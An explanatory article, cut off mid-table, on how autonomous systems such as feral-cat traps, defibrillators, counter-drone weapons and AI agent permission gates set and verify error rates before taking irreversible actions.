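# Error Rates and Irreversible Action: How Autonomous Systems Are Allowed to Act on a Classifier's Output

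## Acting on a classifier's output: the terms and the systems

The Felixer is a stationary machine that kills feral cats in Australia. It detects an animal walking past and classifies it as cat or not cat. If the classification is cat, the machine squirts the animal with a poisonous gel, which kills a cat when it licks the gel off its fur. Reardon-Smith (2025), in *The bush turkey among the cats*, reports that Felixers have also fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs.

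Several other kinds of machine identify a target and then take an irreversible action, meaning one whose main effect nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense. Automated defibrillators shock hearts, underwater robots inject starfish, farm machines spray or burn weeds, and air-defence systems shoot down drones. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks through software or machines, can delete files, send messages and spend money. All these systems depend on a classifier, a program or sensor rule that sorts what it observes into classes such as "cat" and "not cat". Classifiers make mistakes, so somebody has to decide how many are tolerable, how a maker can prove that its machine stays under that number, when a person must approve the action first, and who certifies the result.

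### From sensor reading to action

These systems all follow much the same steps, beginning with a sensor reading. Older Felixers use rangefinders, according to PestSmart, an Australian guide to pest control, while newer ones combine a camera and image-recognition software with lidar, which measures distance by laser light. The classifier then assigns the reading to a class, usually with a confidence score. The system acts only if the score reaches a set level, called the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would not fire at an animal that scores 0.88 as a cat. Some systems also require human confirmation, meaning that a person must approve each action before the machine carries it out. The machine then acts and keeps a record. A Felixer photographs its target so that a ranger can check later what it fired at.

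Operators can also disable the action while the rest of the system runs. Reardon-Smith describes practitioners who leave a trap in camera-only mode for several months, until it stops misclassifying other animals as cats, and only then arm it.

A system can identify an object's type correctly and still lead its operators to act wrongly. In February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near the Mexican border, and lawmakers said afterwards that it belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (Fortune, 2026). The object was a drone, but the military mistook it for somebody else's. Earlier that month the border agency fired a laser at a supposed cartel drone that was apparently a party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026), though the shot hit nothing, according to Fortune. A detector that distinguished drones from balloons perfectly would have prevented the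 shot at the balloon but not the loss of the drone.

### Two errors and four outcomes

A machine of this kind can act on something it should have left alone, or it can fail to act when action was right. Take a trap that meets 10,000 animals, 100 of them cats. Its classifier flags 90 of the cats and, by mistake, 99 of the 9,900 other animals. Every encounter falls into one of four cells:

| | The animal is a target | The animal is not a target |
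|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it, machine acts | True positive: 90 right actions | False positive: 99 wrongful actions |
| Classifier does not flag it, machine holds | False negative: 10 missed actions | True negative: 9,801 animals left alone |

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The other 10% is the false negative rate. Specificity is the share of non-targets that it does not flag, 9,801 out of 9,900, or 99%, which leaves a false positive rate of 1%.

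To know how often the trap is right when it fires, a ranger needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of the classifier's positives that are real targets. The trap fires 189 times and hits a cat 90 times, so its positive predictive value is about 48%. The other 99 firings poison harmless animals, even though the trap wrongly flags only one harmless animal in a hundred.

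The cause is the base rate, which is how common real targets are among everything the system meets. Here it is 1 in 100, so harmless animals outnumber cats by 99 to 1, and a small share of a very large group comes to more than a large share of a small one. In symbols, with sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *q* and base rate *π*:

positive predictive value = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *q*(1 − *π*)) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.48

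The same classifier's positive results are more often correct where targets are common. *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, 2010) analyzes a hypothetical defibrillator with the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In one hospital study, 23% of adults with apparent cardiac arrest had a heart rhythm that calls for a shock. At that base rate, 96.4% of the advised shocks would be correct.

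A sensitivity of 90% means that a classifier flags 90% of the true targets, but it is easily misread as meaning that 90% of the flags are right. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, attributes this mistake to confusion of the inverse: a dog is likely to have four legs, but it does not follow that an animal with four legs is likely to be a dog. Trevethan also warns against treating sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test, because both depend on how strict the test is and on the sample tested. A machine's error rates may therefore change when it is moved to a place with different animals, as when a Felixer, which its makers first designed for the desert, is used in a rainforest.

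How good would the trap's classifier have to be? Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, answers with a single number, the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by false positive rate. For at least a share *α* of flags to be right, the ratio must satisfy:

*s* / *q* ≥ [*α* / (1 − *α*)] × [(1 − *π*) / *π*]

At a base rate of 1%, a classifier needs a ratio of 99 to be right half the time when it identifies a target, and 891 to be right nine times in ten. The trap's ratio is 90, just short of the first figure. If one encounter in ten is a target, the required ratios fall to 9 and 81. Pollanen's paper is about the tools that American courts use to predict violent re-arrest, but the formula holds for any classifier. The paper also contains a proof that rescaling the scores, so that a stated confidence of 90% is correct 90% of the time, does not change the ratio at each corresponding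 threshold, so rescaling makes the scores more useful but does not help the classifier tell a cat from a koala.

Overall accuracy, the share of all encounters that the classifier gets right, is a poor guide here. The trap scores 98.9%, but a trap with a dead battery, which never fires, would score 99%. Krauthamer and colleagues make the same point about heart rhythms. Where most rhythms need a shock, a device that advises a shock for every patient has good overall accuracy but no practical value.

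### One per cent of what?

"The system has a 1% error rate" means little until somebody names the denominator. Suppose that the trap's 10,000 encounters take a year, that it runs day and night, and that it still kills its 90 cats. Four readings of "1%" then give very different numbers of wrongful actions:

| What "1%" refers to | One machine, per year | 500 machines, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with non-targets | 99 | 49,500 |
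| Actions | 0.9 | 455 |
| Hours of operation | 88 | 43,800 |
| Years of operation | 0.01 | 5 |

The strictest reading allows almost 10,000 times fewer wrongful actions than the loosest. Even the per-action reading is harder to meet than it looks, because to meet it the classifier could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless animals.

An error that is rare for one machine can be likely across a fleet. If each of 500 machines has a 1% chance of a wrongful action in a year, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful action that year is above 99%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because machines that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they encounter the same unfamiliar animal, so errors may occur in clusters.

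*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) distinguishes this fleet-wide risk, the chance that a system flags at least one innocent person, from the chance that a particular flag is right. The fleet-wide risk grows with the number of people screened, while the reliability of each flag starts to degrade once the expected false flags roughly equal the true ones. The trap is about at that point, with 99 false flags and 90 true ones.

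Growth in data volume can also cancel out an improvement in the classifier. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) describes this in network monitoring, where an analyst has to look at each false alarm. Over nearly twenty years, false positive rates fell by about a factor of ten, while the volume of data grew by much more.

Engineers in the process industries convert failures per use into failures per year with a simple formula. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, multiply the number of times a year that a safety device has to respond by the probability that it fails each time. Their example is a valve that must open when gas pressure climbs too high. To keep to one failure in a hundred years, the valve may fail 0.5% of the time if it has to open twice a year, but only 0.05%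 of the time if it has to open twenty times a year. The valve's failures are missed actions, but the same multiplication works for wrongful ones. A trap with an unchanged false positive rate will do ten times the damage on a track with ten times the wildlife.

With AI agents, the volumes are even larger. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual steps in which an agent uses a piece of software. About 0.8% of them, or some 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate relies on labels assigned by an AI model, and some of the calls may have been simulations. Counting individual calls also misses the combined effect of a series of steps that each look harmless.

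### When "positive" means stop

For a trap, "positive" means that the system should act. For a permission gate, which allows or blocks an AI agent's action before it runs, "positive" usually means that the action should not run, because the classifier is looking for danger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes such a gate in the company's programming agent, defines the false positive rate as the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks, and the false negative rate as the share of dangerous actions that it allows.

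The serious harm therefore comes from a different error in each system. A false positive at the trap poisons a koala, while one at the gate typically just makes the agent try again. The gate's harmful error is the false negative, which lets the agent wipe the database. An advertised low false positive rate is thus a claim about safety for the trap, but mostly about convenience for the gate.

A wrongful action is an irreversible action on something the system should have left alone, and a missed action is a failure to act when action was right. These terms keep the same meaning whichever class the classifier calls "positive". Poisoning the koala and wiping the database are wrongful actions, while letting a cat walk past the trap and blocking a harmless command are missed actions.

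### Degrees of irreversibility

Irreversibility comes in degrees. The five-minute trading halt, in which a stock exchange pauses dealing in a share after a sharp price move, is at the mild end. It ends by itself and leaves nothing to repair, though some traders may lose money while they wait.

The next most reversible actions are those that somebody must undo, but with little effort. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives the example of an agent that books a meeting wrongly and can simply rebook it. The loss of something that money can replace, such as a crop plant or a drone, comes next. Actions whose effects have already reached other people are harder still to reverse. IMDA contrasts the meeting with an email to outsiders, and also mentions contracts and sales, which create obligations. A leaked secret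 belongs in this group too, because the sender cannot make the reader forget it. The death of an animal or a person is the least reversible outcome.

How reversible an action is depends partly on what people have prepared. Deleting a file, for example, causes a permanent loss only if there is no backup. Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, when the European Commission considers adding a use of AI to the high-risk list, it must weigh how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. But outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible.

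Some companies already grade agents' actions in this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale of harm from 0 to 10, on which 0 is a fully reversible local action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is about as bad as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. A single scale like this combines how bad a mistake is with how permanent it is. Dayos, a software company among IMDA's case studies, scores each type of IT request separately for severity, for reversibility and for whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent resets passwords without an engineer, proposes changes to the chart of accounts for an engineer to approve, and does not touch security settings.

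The systems below are ordered roughly by the severity of their actions, from mild to severe. AI agents come last because their actions cover most of that range.

| System | What it senses | What it does | What a wrongful action costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halts | Prices and orders | Pauses trading | Minutes of lost trading |
| Weed-killing machines | Images of plants | Sprays or burns the plant | A crop plant |
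| Sea-lice lasers | Images of farmed salmon | Fires a laser at the louse | An injured fish |
| Starfish-killing robots | Underwater images | Injects the starfish | Another reef animal |
| Feral-cat traps | Shape and movement; camera images | Squirts poisonous gel | A pet, a lamb or a native animal |
| Defibrillators | The heart's electrical rhythm | Delivers or advises a shock | Disruption of a working heartbeat |
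| Counter-drone and air-defence systems | Radar, radio signals, images | Disables or shoots down the target | A friendly drone, or an aircraft with people aboard |
| AI agents with a permission gate | The proposed action and the user's instructions | Runs or blocks the action | Anything from a scratch file to a company's secrets |

Failing to act can be as irreversible as acting wrongly. A robot that misses a starfish today may find it again tomorrow, but if a defibrillator withholds a shock from a heart in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that pumps no blood, the patient will die within minutes unless someone else intervenes.

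## How the costs of the two errors fix the threshold

A defibrillator should act on weaker evidence than a cat trap, because failing to shock a patient who needs it does far more harm than failing to trap a cat. Designers can use simple algebra to calculate the threshold from the harm each of the two errors does.

Suppose that a machine meets something that is a real target with probability *p*. A right action gains *B* and a wrongful action loses *L*, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*L*, so it does more good than harm only if *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*L*. Rearranging gives the rule for acting:

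*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

When the harm of a wrongful action (*L*) equals the benefit of a right one (*B*), the machine should act if the probability that the action is right is above 50%. If a wrongful action is 50 times as bad as a right action is good, the threshold rises to 50/51, or about 98%. If a right action is 50 times as good as a wrongful one is bad, it falls to about 2%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost.

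The rule needs a true probability, so a classifier's raw scores may first need the rescaling that Pollanen discusses.

### Adding the base rate

A ranger deciding whether to arm a trap at all has no single animal in view, only the trap's error rates and some idea of how common pests are. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. If 1 encounter in 100 is a pest, the odds before the classifier has looked at the animal (the prior odds) are 1 to 99. The odds once it has flagged the animal (the posterior odds) are:

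posterior odds = prior odds × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

For the trap's actions as a whole to do more good than harm, the posterior odds must exceed *L*/*B*. With base rate *π*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *q*, that means:

[*π* / (1 − *π*)] × (*s* / *q*) > *L* / *B*

Suppose that rangers judge killing a protected animal to be 50 times as bad as letting a pest pass, that 1 encounter in 100 is with a pest, and that the trap kills half of the pests it encounters. For the trap to do more good than harm, (1/99) × (0.5/*q*) must exceed 50, so *q* must be below 1 in 9,900. Equivalently, in 10,000 encounters the trap kills 50 of the 100 pests, and killing one of the 9,900 other animals cancels that benefit. With the same 50-to-1 weighting, a trap that kills 90 cats and 99 other animals does 55 times as much harm as good.

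Medical researchers use the same calculation, which they call net benefit, to judge whether a prediction is worth acting on. *Intercontinental validation of a clinical prediction model*, which tests a forecast of death after a hip fracture, defines it as (sensitivity × base rate) − (false positive rate × share of non-targets × odds at the threshold). For the rangers' trap, net benefit is zero at exactly 1 in 9,900.

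The tolerable false positive rate changes a great deal with the cost ratio and the base rate. For a trap with 50% sensitivity, the limits are:

| Cost ratio *L*/*B* | 1 encounter in 1,000 is a pest | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,998 | 1 in 198 | 1 in 18 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,980 | 1 in 1,980 | 1 in 180 |
| 50 | 1 in 99,900 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 900 |
| 500 | 1 in 999,000 | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 9,000 |

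Better sensitivity helps much less. Even if a trap caught every pest, the limit on mistakes would only double, to 1 in 4,950 in the rangers' case. The limit also becomes stricter as a trap succeeds and pests become rarer.

A trap that exactly meets the limit only breaks even, and a better threshold can improve on that. Suppose the trap fires 51 times and kills 50 pests and one protected animal. In 41 of those firings, the image was so clear that no mistake was possible. In the other ten, which killed nine pests and the protected animal, the trap was only 90% sure. If a pest counts as 1 and a protected animal as −50, the ten doubtful firings did 41 units of net harm, which cancelled the 41 units gained from the clear ones. With its threshold at 98%, the trap would have skipped the doubtful firings and finished 41 units ahead. The ranger can therefore use the error rates to decide whether to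 arm the trap, and *L*/(*L* + *B*) as the confidence threshold for each firing.

### Capping wrongful actions first

A designer can also limit the rate of wrongful actions first, then catch as many targets as that limit allows. This approach goes back to the statisticians Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). Without hoping to know whether each separate hypothesis is true, they looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run. Someone following such a rule might reject a true hypothesis no more than once in a hundred times, while still rejecting false ones often enough. For a trap, the hypothesis is that the animal is harmless. The designer fixes the largest share of harmless animals that the trap may fire at, then picks the threshold that gives the highest sensitivity within that limit.

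*Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) explains that both methods set a threshold on the same probability. A designer who knows *L* and *B* can calculate the threshold in advance, but one who starts from a cap must first find out how the classifier scores harmless animals, because the threshold is the score that only the permitted share of them exceed. According to *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), designers who hold the error rate in a sample at the cap will probably have a true rate well above it. They need a stricter threshold, by an amount that depends on the sample size.

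A cap on one error can also leave the other very high. Rava and Gang (2026) show this in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, using data on whether American defendants reoffended. They capped one error at 25% and ran the test on 1,000 splits of the data. The capped error typically stayed below 25%, but the other was far above it. When they let the classifier return no decision on doubtful cases, both errors typically stayed under 25%. However, somebody else must deal with the undecided cases, and the error rates no longer include them.

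In statistics the cap is usually 5%, which *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes as a longstanding convention. Neyman and Pearson offered no number for general use. They compared the problem to a court that must weigh convicting an innocent man against acquitting a guilty one, and wrote that the answer depends on, among other things, whether the punishment is death or a fine. In their view, the investigator could use mathematics to control the two risks but had to decide how to balance them.

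### Who bears the harm

The cost rule suits a farmer with a weed-burning machine, because the farmer can measure both the gain from killing weeds and the loss from burning crop plants by the size of the harvest. A fixed cap on burned crop plants would make little sense if burning a few more meant killing enough weeds to increase the harvest.

The case is different when one party gains and another loses. If a trap poisons a neighbour's dog, the neighbour gains little from the native birds the trap saves, and may not think money makes up for the loss. Under the cost rule, the dog's risk is higher where cats are common, because killing more cats can offset killing more dogs. In the table above, the limit loosens from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 900 when pests rise from 1 in 100 encounters to 1 in 10. Under a cap, every dog that walks past runs the same small risk, however many cats live nearby. This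 is a good reason to prefer a cap when the machine endangers people or animals who never agreed to the exchange.

Some losses may not be tradable. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) argues that people do not value a species in the same way as money, a beach or a friendship, and that putting them all on one scale distorts them. He does not claim that a species is infinitely valuable. On this view, it is wrong to weigh the number of cats killed against the death of a rare marsupial, and a cap on marsupial deaths fits better. The objection is weaker if the cats would have eaten more of the same marsupials than the trap poisons, because a ranger can then directly compare marsupials saved with marsupials killed.

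One weakness of a cap is that it doesn't account for the base rate. Suppose the rangers' trap fires at 1 harmless animal in 10,000 and still catches half the pests, but pests have dwindled to 1 encounter in 1,000. In 10,000 encounters, it now kills five pests and one harmless animal. It still meets a cap of 1 in 10,000, but with a cost ratio of 50 it does ten times as much harm as good. A designer can avoid this by calculating both thresholds and using the stricter one.

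### Why irreversible actions need more certainty

The calculations so far assume that the machine either acts or leaves its target alone for good, but often it can also wait and look again. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why this matters for irreversible choices, and Henry developed the same idea that year. Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein retells it, is a redwood forest that the authorities might open to loggers. The authorities can't preserve the forest once it has been cleared, but if they wait, they can still have it cleared later, when they know more about what it is worth. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefit of the irreversible choice should be "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value" or "quasi-option value".

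The same reasoning applies to a trap. Suppose an animal is 99% likely to be a cat and the cost ratio is still 50. The trap can fire now, or it can take a second look that will show for certain what the animal is. If the animal is a cat, there is an 80% chance it will still be within range after that look.

| Choice | If it is a cat (99%) | If it is protected (1%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
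| Never fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire now | +1 | −50 | +0.49 |
| Look again, then fire only at a cat | +0.8 | 0 | +0.79 |

Firing now passes the *L*/(*L* + *B*) test, since 99% is above 98%, but looking again is better by 0.30, which is the option value. If *r* is the chance that the target will still be there, acting at once gains only the part of *B* that waiting would lose. The threshold for acting immediately therefore becomes:

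*p* > *L* / [*L* + (1 − *r*)*B*]

With *r* at 80%, the threshold is about 99.6%, which means odds of 250 to 1 instead of 50 to 1.

The trap waits because it cannot undo a poisoning. If a vet could cure a wrongly poisoned animal at a cost of 1, firing now would average +0.98 and there would be no reason to look again. Permanence makes the harm more serious and makes later information useless, effects that Sunstein treats as separate meanings of irreversibility. A designer who has already counted an animal's death in *L* should not increase *L* again because death is permanent, but should still ask whether the machine can take a second look before firing.

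According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, there is nothing to gain by waiting when further information cannot resolve the ignorance. Repeated photographs of the same animal from the same angle in the same fog, for example, may add almost no information. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anybody acted. Camera-only mode meets this condition for traps, because operators can study the classifier's mistakes without killing anything. Option value is also not always large. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than more conventional valuation questions.

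Doctors face a similar choice when they can order a test before treating. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one the doctor treats without further testing, and in between the doctor tests first. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and the treatment. A machine can do the same, ignoring unlikely targets, acting on near-certain ones, and taking another reading or calling a person for the rest. The 15-second wait before some trading halts is a simple form of this.

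### When delay is irreversible too

During a cardiac arrest, each minute of delay reduces the benefit of a shock. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit of a needed shock is 20 times the harm of a needless one, and that the heart is 60% likely to need it. Shocking now gives an average net benefit of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 1, or 11.6. Another minute of analysis would settle whether the shock is needed but halve its benefit, so waiting gives only 0.6 × 10, or 6. The defibrillator should shock at once, even though 40% of such shocks would be needless.

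A minute before an incoming missile would hit, the crew may lose almost nothing by taking another look, so *r* is close to 1 and they should demand near-certainty. In the last few seconds, *r* falls towards zero and the required probability falls too, but never below *L*/(*L* + *B*). A crew that might be looking at an airliner therefore still needs strong evidence at the last moment.

Option value does not always favour holding back. Sunstein notes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", because emissions stay in the atmosphere but the money spent on cutting them cannot be recovered either. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that the effect on initial investment is predictable if policy is irreversible in only one direction, but can go either way if it is irreversible in both. A machine's designer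 has to compare what a moment's delay would lose with what it could reveal.

### If nobody can measure the costs

All these formulas need values for *L* and *B*, and critics doubt that anyone can supply them. For example, someone would have to decide how many feral cats one koala is worth. Feng and colleagues say that assigning such costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral". Neyman and Pearson (1928) had already written in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* that an investigator's reasons for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis can "very rarely be expressed in numerical terms".

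The usual reply is that whoever chooses a threshold has accepted a ratio, whether or not they wrote it down. If a machine acts at probability *t*, the implied ratio *L*/*B* is *t*/(1 − *t*). An operator who lets a trap fire at 90% accepts that killing nine cats makes up for killing one koala, and at 99% it takes 99 cats. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Caps also imply ratios, since each amounts to a probability threshold.

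People often don't need an exact ratio to decide whether to use a classifier. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* assesses a classifier at every threshold from 5% to 30%. A 5% threshold treats a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and a 30% threshold treats it as about 2.3 times as bad. If the classifier is useful across the whole range, people who disagree about the ratio can still agree to use it. The same check works for traps. A trap that kills 90 cats and 99 other animals is worth arming only for somebody who values a harmless animal at less than one cat. A trap that kills 5,000 cats for each protected animal is worth arming at any ratio below 5,000. The exact ratio matters only for traps that fall between these two.

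The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it has limits. If a threshold is a factory setting that nobody thought about, the implied ratio describes what the machine does, not what anyone believes. The ratio is also wrong if the scores are wrong. If only 60% of the animals that score 0.9 are really cats, the implied ratio at that score is 1.5, not 9. And somebody who shares Sunstein's view of species can accept the calculation while denying that it measures what a koala is worth. The people who have to approve a threshold can still use the calculation to see its consequences.

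### No worse than a human?

Regulators can try to avoid using *L* and *B* by comparing the machine with the person it replaces. For driverless cars, this standard is called positive risk balance. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces it to a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it is expected to do less harm than human drivers. The standard is appealing because refusing a machine that does less harm means accepting more deaths. If a machine makes fewer errors of both kinds, it is better whatever the cost ratio. But if a trap kills half as many pets as the hunters it replaces and a fifth fewer of the cats it is meant to kill, whether it is better depends on *L* and *B*.

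It is also unclear which humans a system should be compared with. Koopman and Widen imagine the makers of a new driverless car comparing its record on empty city streets in good weather with that of average drivers, some of them drunk, in twelve-year-old cars on dangerous roads in snow. Such differences can easily determine the result of the comparison. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Some traps have no obvious human counterpart, because no person would otherwise stand beside the track all night.

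A fair comparison is between a machine and a person with the same equipment, because an average can hide the effect of the automation itself. Suppose driverless cars have 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, and turning on the computer driver makes the same car more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis estimating that early users of one driver-assistance feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

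Averages also leave out who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen ask whether the public would accept cars that halved road deaths if every remaining victim were a child getting on or off a school bus. They argue that the machine must do no worse than a human, and that its makers should also show that it does not shift risk onto vulnerable groups or behave in ways that would count as negligence in a human driver.

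Better averages may not satisfy the public either. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. In one case he describes, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian at nearly full speed and stopped, roughly as a human driver might have, but then drove off again with the pedestrian trapped underneath, which no reasonable human would have done. Koopman's prediction is about public opinion, and people can be wrong to ignore the lives that a machine saves. Still, a mistake that no human would make often points to a specific fault, and a good average is a poor excuse for a fault that the maker could have fixed at reasonable cost.

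## How many trials prove an error rate: the defibrillator standard

After choosing a tolerable error rate, a maker has to show that the machine stays below it, usually by running many tests and counting the mistakes. The lower the rate, the more tests this takes. One example is the automated external defibrillator, the portable machine that airports and gyms keep for treating cardiac arrest. In 1997 the American Heart Association published goals for both kinds of error and the minimum test size it would accept as evidence. Researchers have since checked thousands of the machines' decisions in real emergencies.

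### The rule of three

Suppose a machine passes *n* tests without a mistake. Its true error rate may still be above zero, since a machine that errs once in a thousand tests will usually get through a hundred of them without trouble. If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

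(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A machine with an error rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score in n trials. Mistakes during the test raise this limit to about 4.7/n with one mistake and about 7.8/n with three.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed with no mistakes | With one mistake | With three mistakes |
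|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 7,750 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.75 million | 7.75 million |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices. Its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) for the Powerheart defibrillators reports a trial in which the machine detected all 92 episodes that called for a shock. When a trial has no misses, the rule of three estimates the upper limit on the miss rate as three divided by the number of episodes, which here is about 3.3%. The FDA's lower limit for sensitivity is 96.8%, which allows a miss rate of up to 3.2%.

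The rangers' trap, which had to fire at fewer than 1 in 9,900 harmless animals, would need a far longer test. It would have to let 29,700 harmless animals pass without firing once, which would take three years at 9,900 a year.

A machine's true error rate also has to be well below the limit its maker wants to prove. A machine with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of a 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 tests without a mistake.

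### When the bound is wrong

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, but repeated tests on the same individual often aren't. Testers of defibrillators use strips, which are short recordings of the heart's electrical activity from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Krauthamer and colleagues warn that strips from one patient may be correlated, which changes the confidence interval. Suppose a machine makes no mistakes on 300 strips, ten from each of 30 patients. If each patient's strips are so alike that the machine would get all ten right or all ten wrong, the test has covered only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

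Statistical methods that account for repeated tests on the same patient can give misleading confidence limits when there are no errors. Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*, used such a method on recordings from Paris. The defibrillator correctly classified all 16 analyses of normal heart rhythm, which came from 12 patients, and they report a lower confidence limit of 100%. Even if all 16 analyses were independent, the limit should be about 87% at the 90% confidence level they used. The method probably estimates uncertainty from differences between patients' results, and here there were none.

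Test recordings may also be cleaner than those made in the field, so a test can miss errors that occur when chest compressions disturb the ECG. *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* gives results for an algorithm that analyses five-second windows. The algorithm's specificity for asystole, the flat line of a heart with no electrical activity, was 90.6% during compressions and 96.9% once they had stopped for one to two seconds.

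The evidence also applies to only one version of the software. The Powerheart trial enrolled 156 patients, but the researchers excluded the first 15 because the detection algorithm changed after those patients had been studied. Later models kept the algorithm, so the manufacturer, Cardiac Science, could combine field recordings from several models over 17 years. A company that retrained its classifier every month could not build a sample like that for any one version.

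### Rates too low to test

Some error rates are so low that nobody can prove them by testing in advance. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers requirements such as one failure in a billion hours for software that an airliner needs to fly safely. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to prove that rate, or about 340,000 years on one machine. If they know only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, they can give it roughly even odds of running that long again. The paper also considers other kinds of evidence, including experience with similar products, backup programs written by separate teams and mathematical proof, and concludes that these would still not be enough to prove such a low rate.

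Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. If the maker updated the software during that time, it would also have to argue that the earlier miles still counted.

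The error rates tolerated in defibrillators are a few per cent or more, so a maker can test them with a few hundred strips.

### How a defibrillator decides

The rescuer switches on the machine and sticks two pads to the patient's chest. The pads record the ECG and can deliver the shock. In a standard analysis, the rescuer stops compressions while the machine records the heart's rhythm, which takes five seconds on the model that Didon and colleagues studied. The software measures features of the trace, such as its rate and the size of its waves, and classifies the rhythm as shockable or non-shockable. If the rhythm is shockable, the machine stores energy in a capacitor, then either delivers the shock or prompts the rescuer to press a button. The rescuer resumes cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which combines chest compressions with breaths, and the machine normally analyzes the rhythm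 again after two minutes.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Le (2022), in *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms*, describe several ways to classify a rhythm as shockable or not. Ventricular fibrillation looks roughly like a sine wave, so one method adds the trace to a copy of itself shifted by half a period, and the peaks and troughs mostly cancel out. A normal heartbeat has sharp, separate spikes, which cancel much less. If the remainder is below a threshold, 0.625 in the version they describe, the program classifies the rhythm as shockable. Another method measures how much of the time the signal is away from its baseline, because a normal trace stays close to the baseline between beats.

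In the studies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, simple rules like these had specificities well above 95% but detected fewer than 90% of shockable rhythms. Newer designs combine many measurements through machine learning or use a neural network that learns features directly from the trace.

### The 1997 goals

Kerber and colleagues wrote the American Heart Association's goals, with a separate goal for each type of rhythm so that a maker could not use good results on one rhythm to hide poor results on another.

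| Rhythm | Goal | Minimum number of strips | Minimum for the lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
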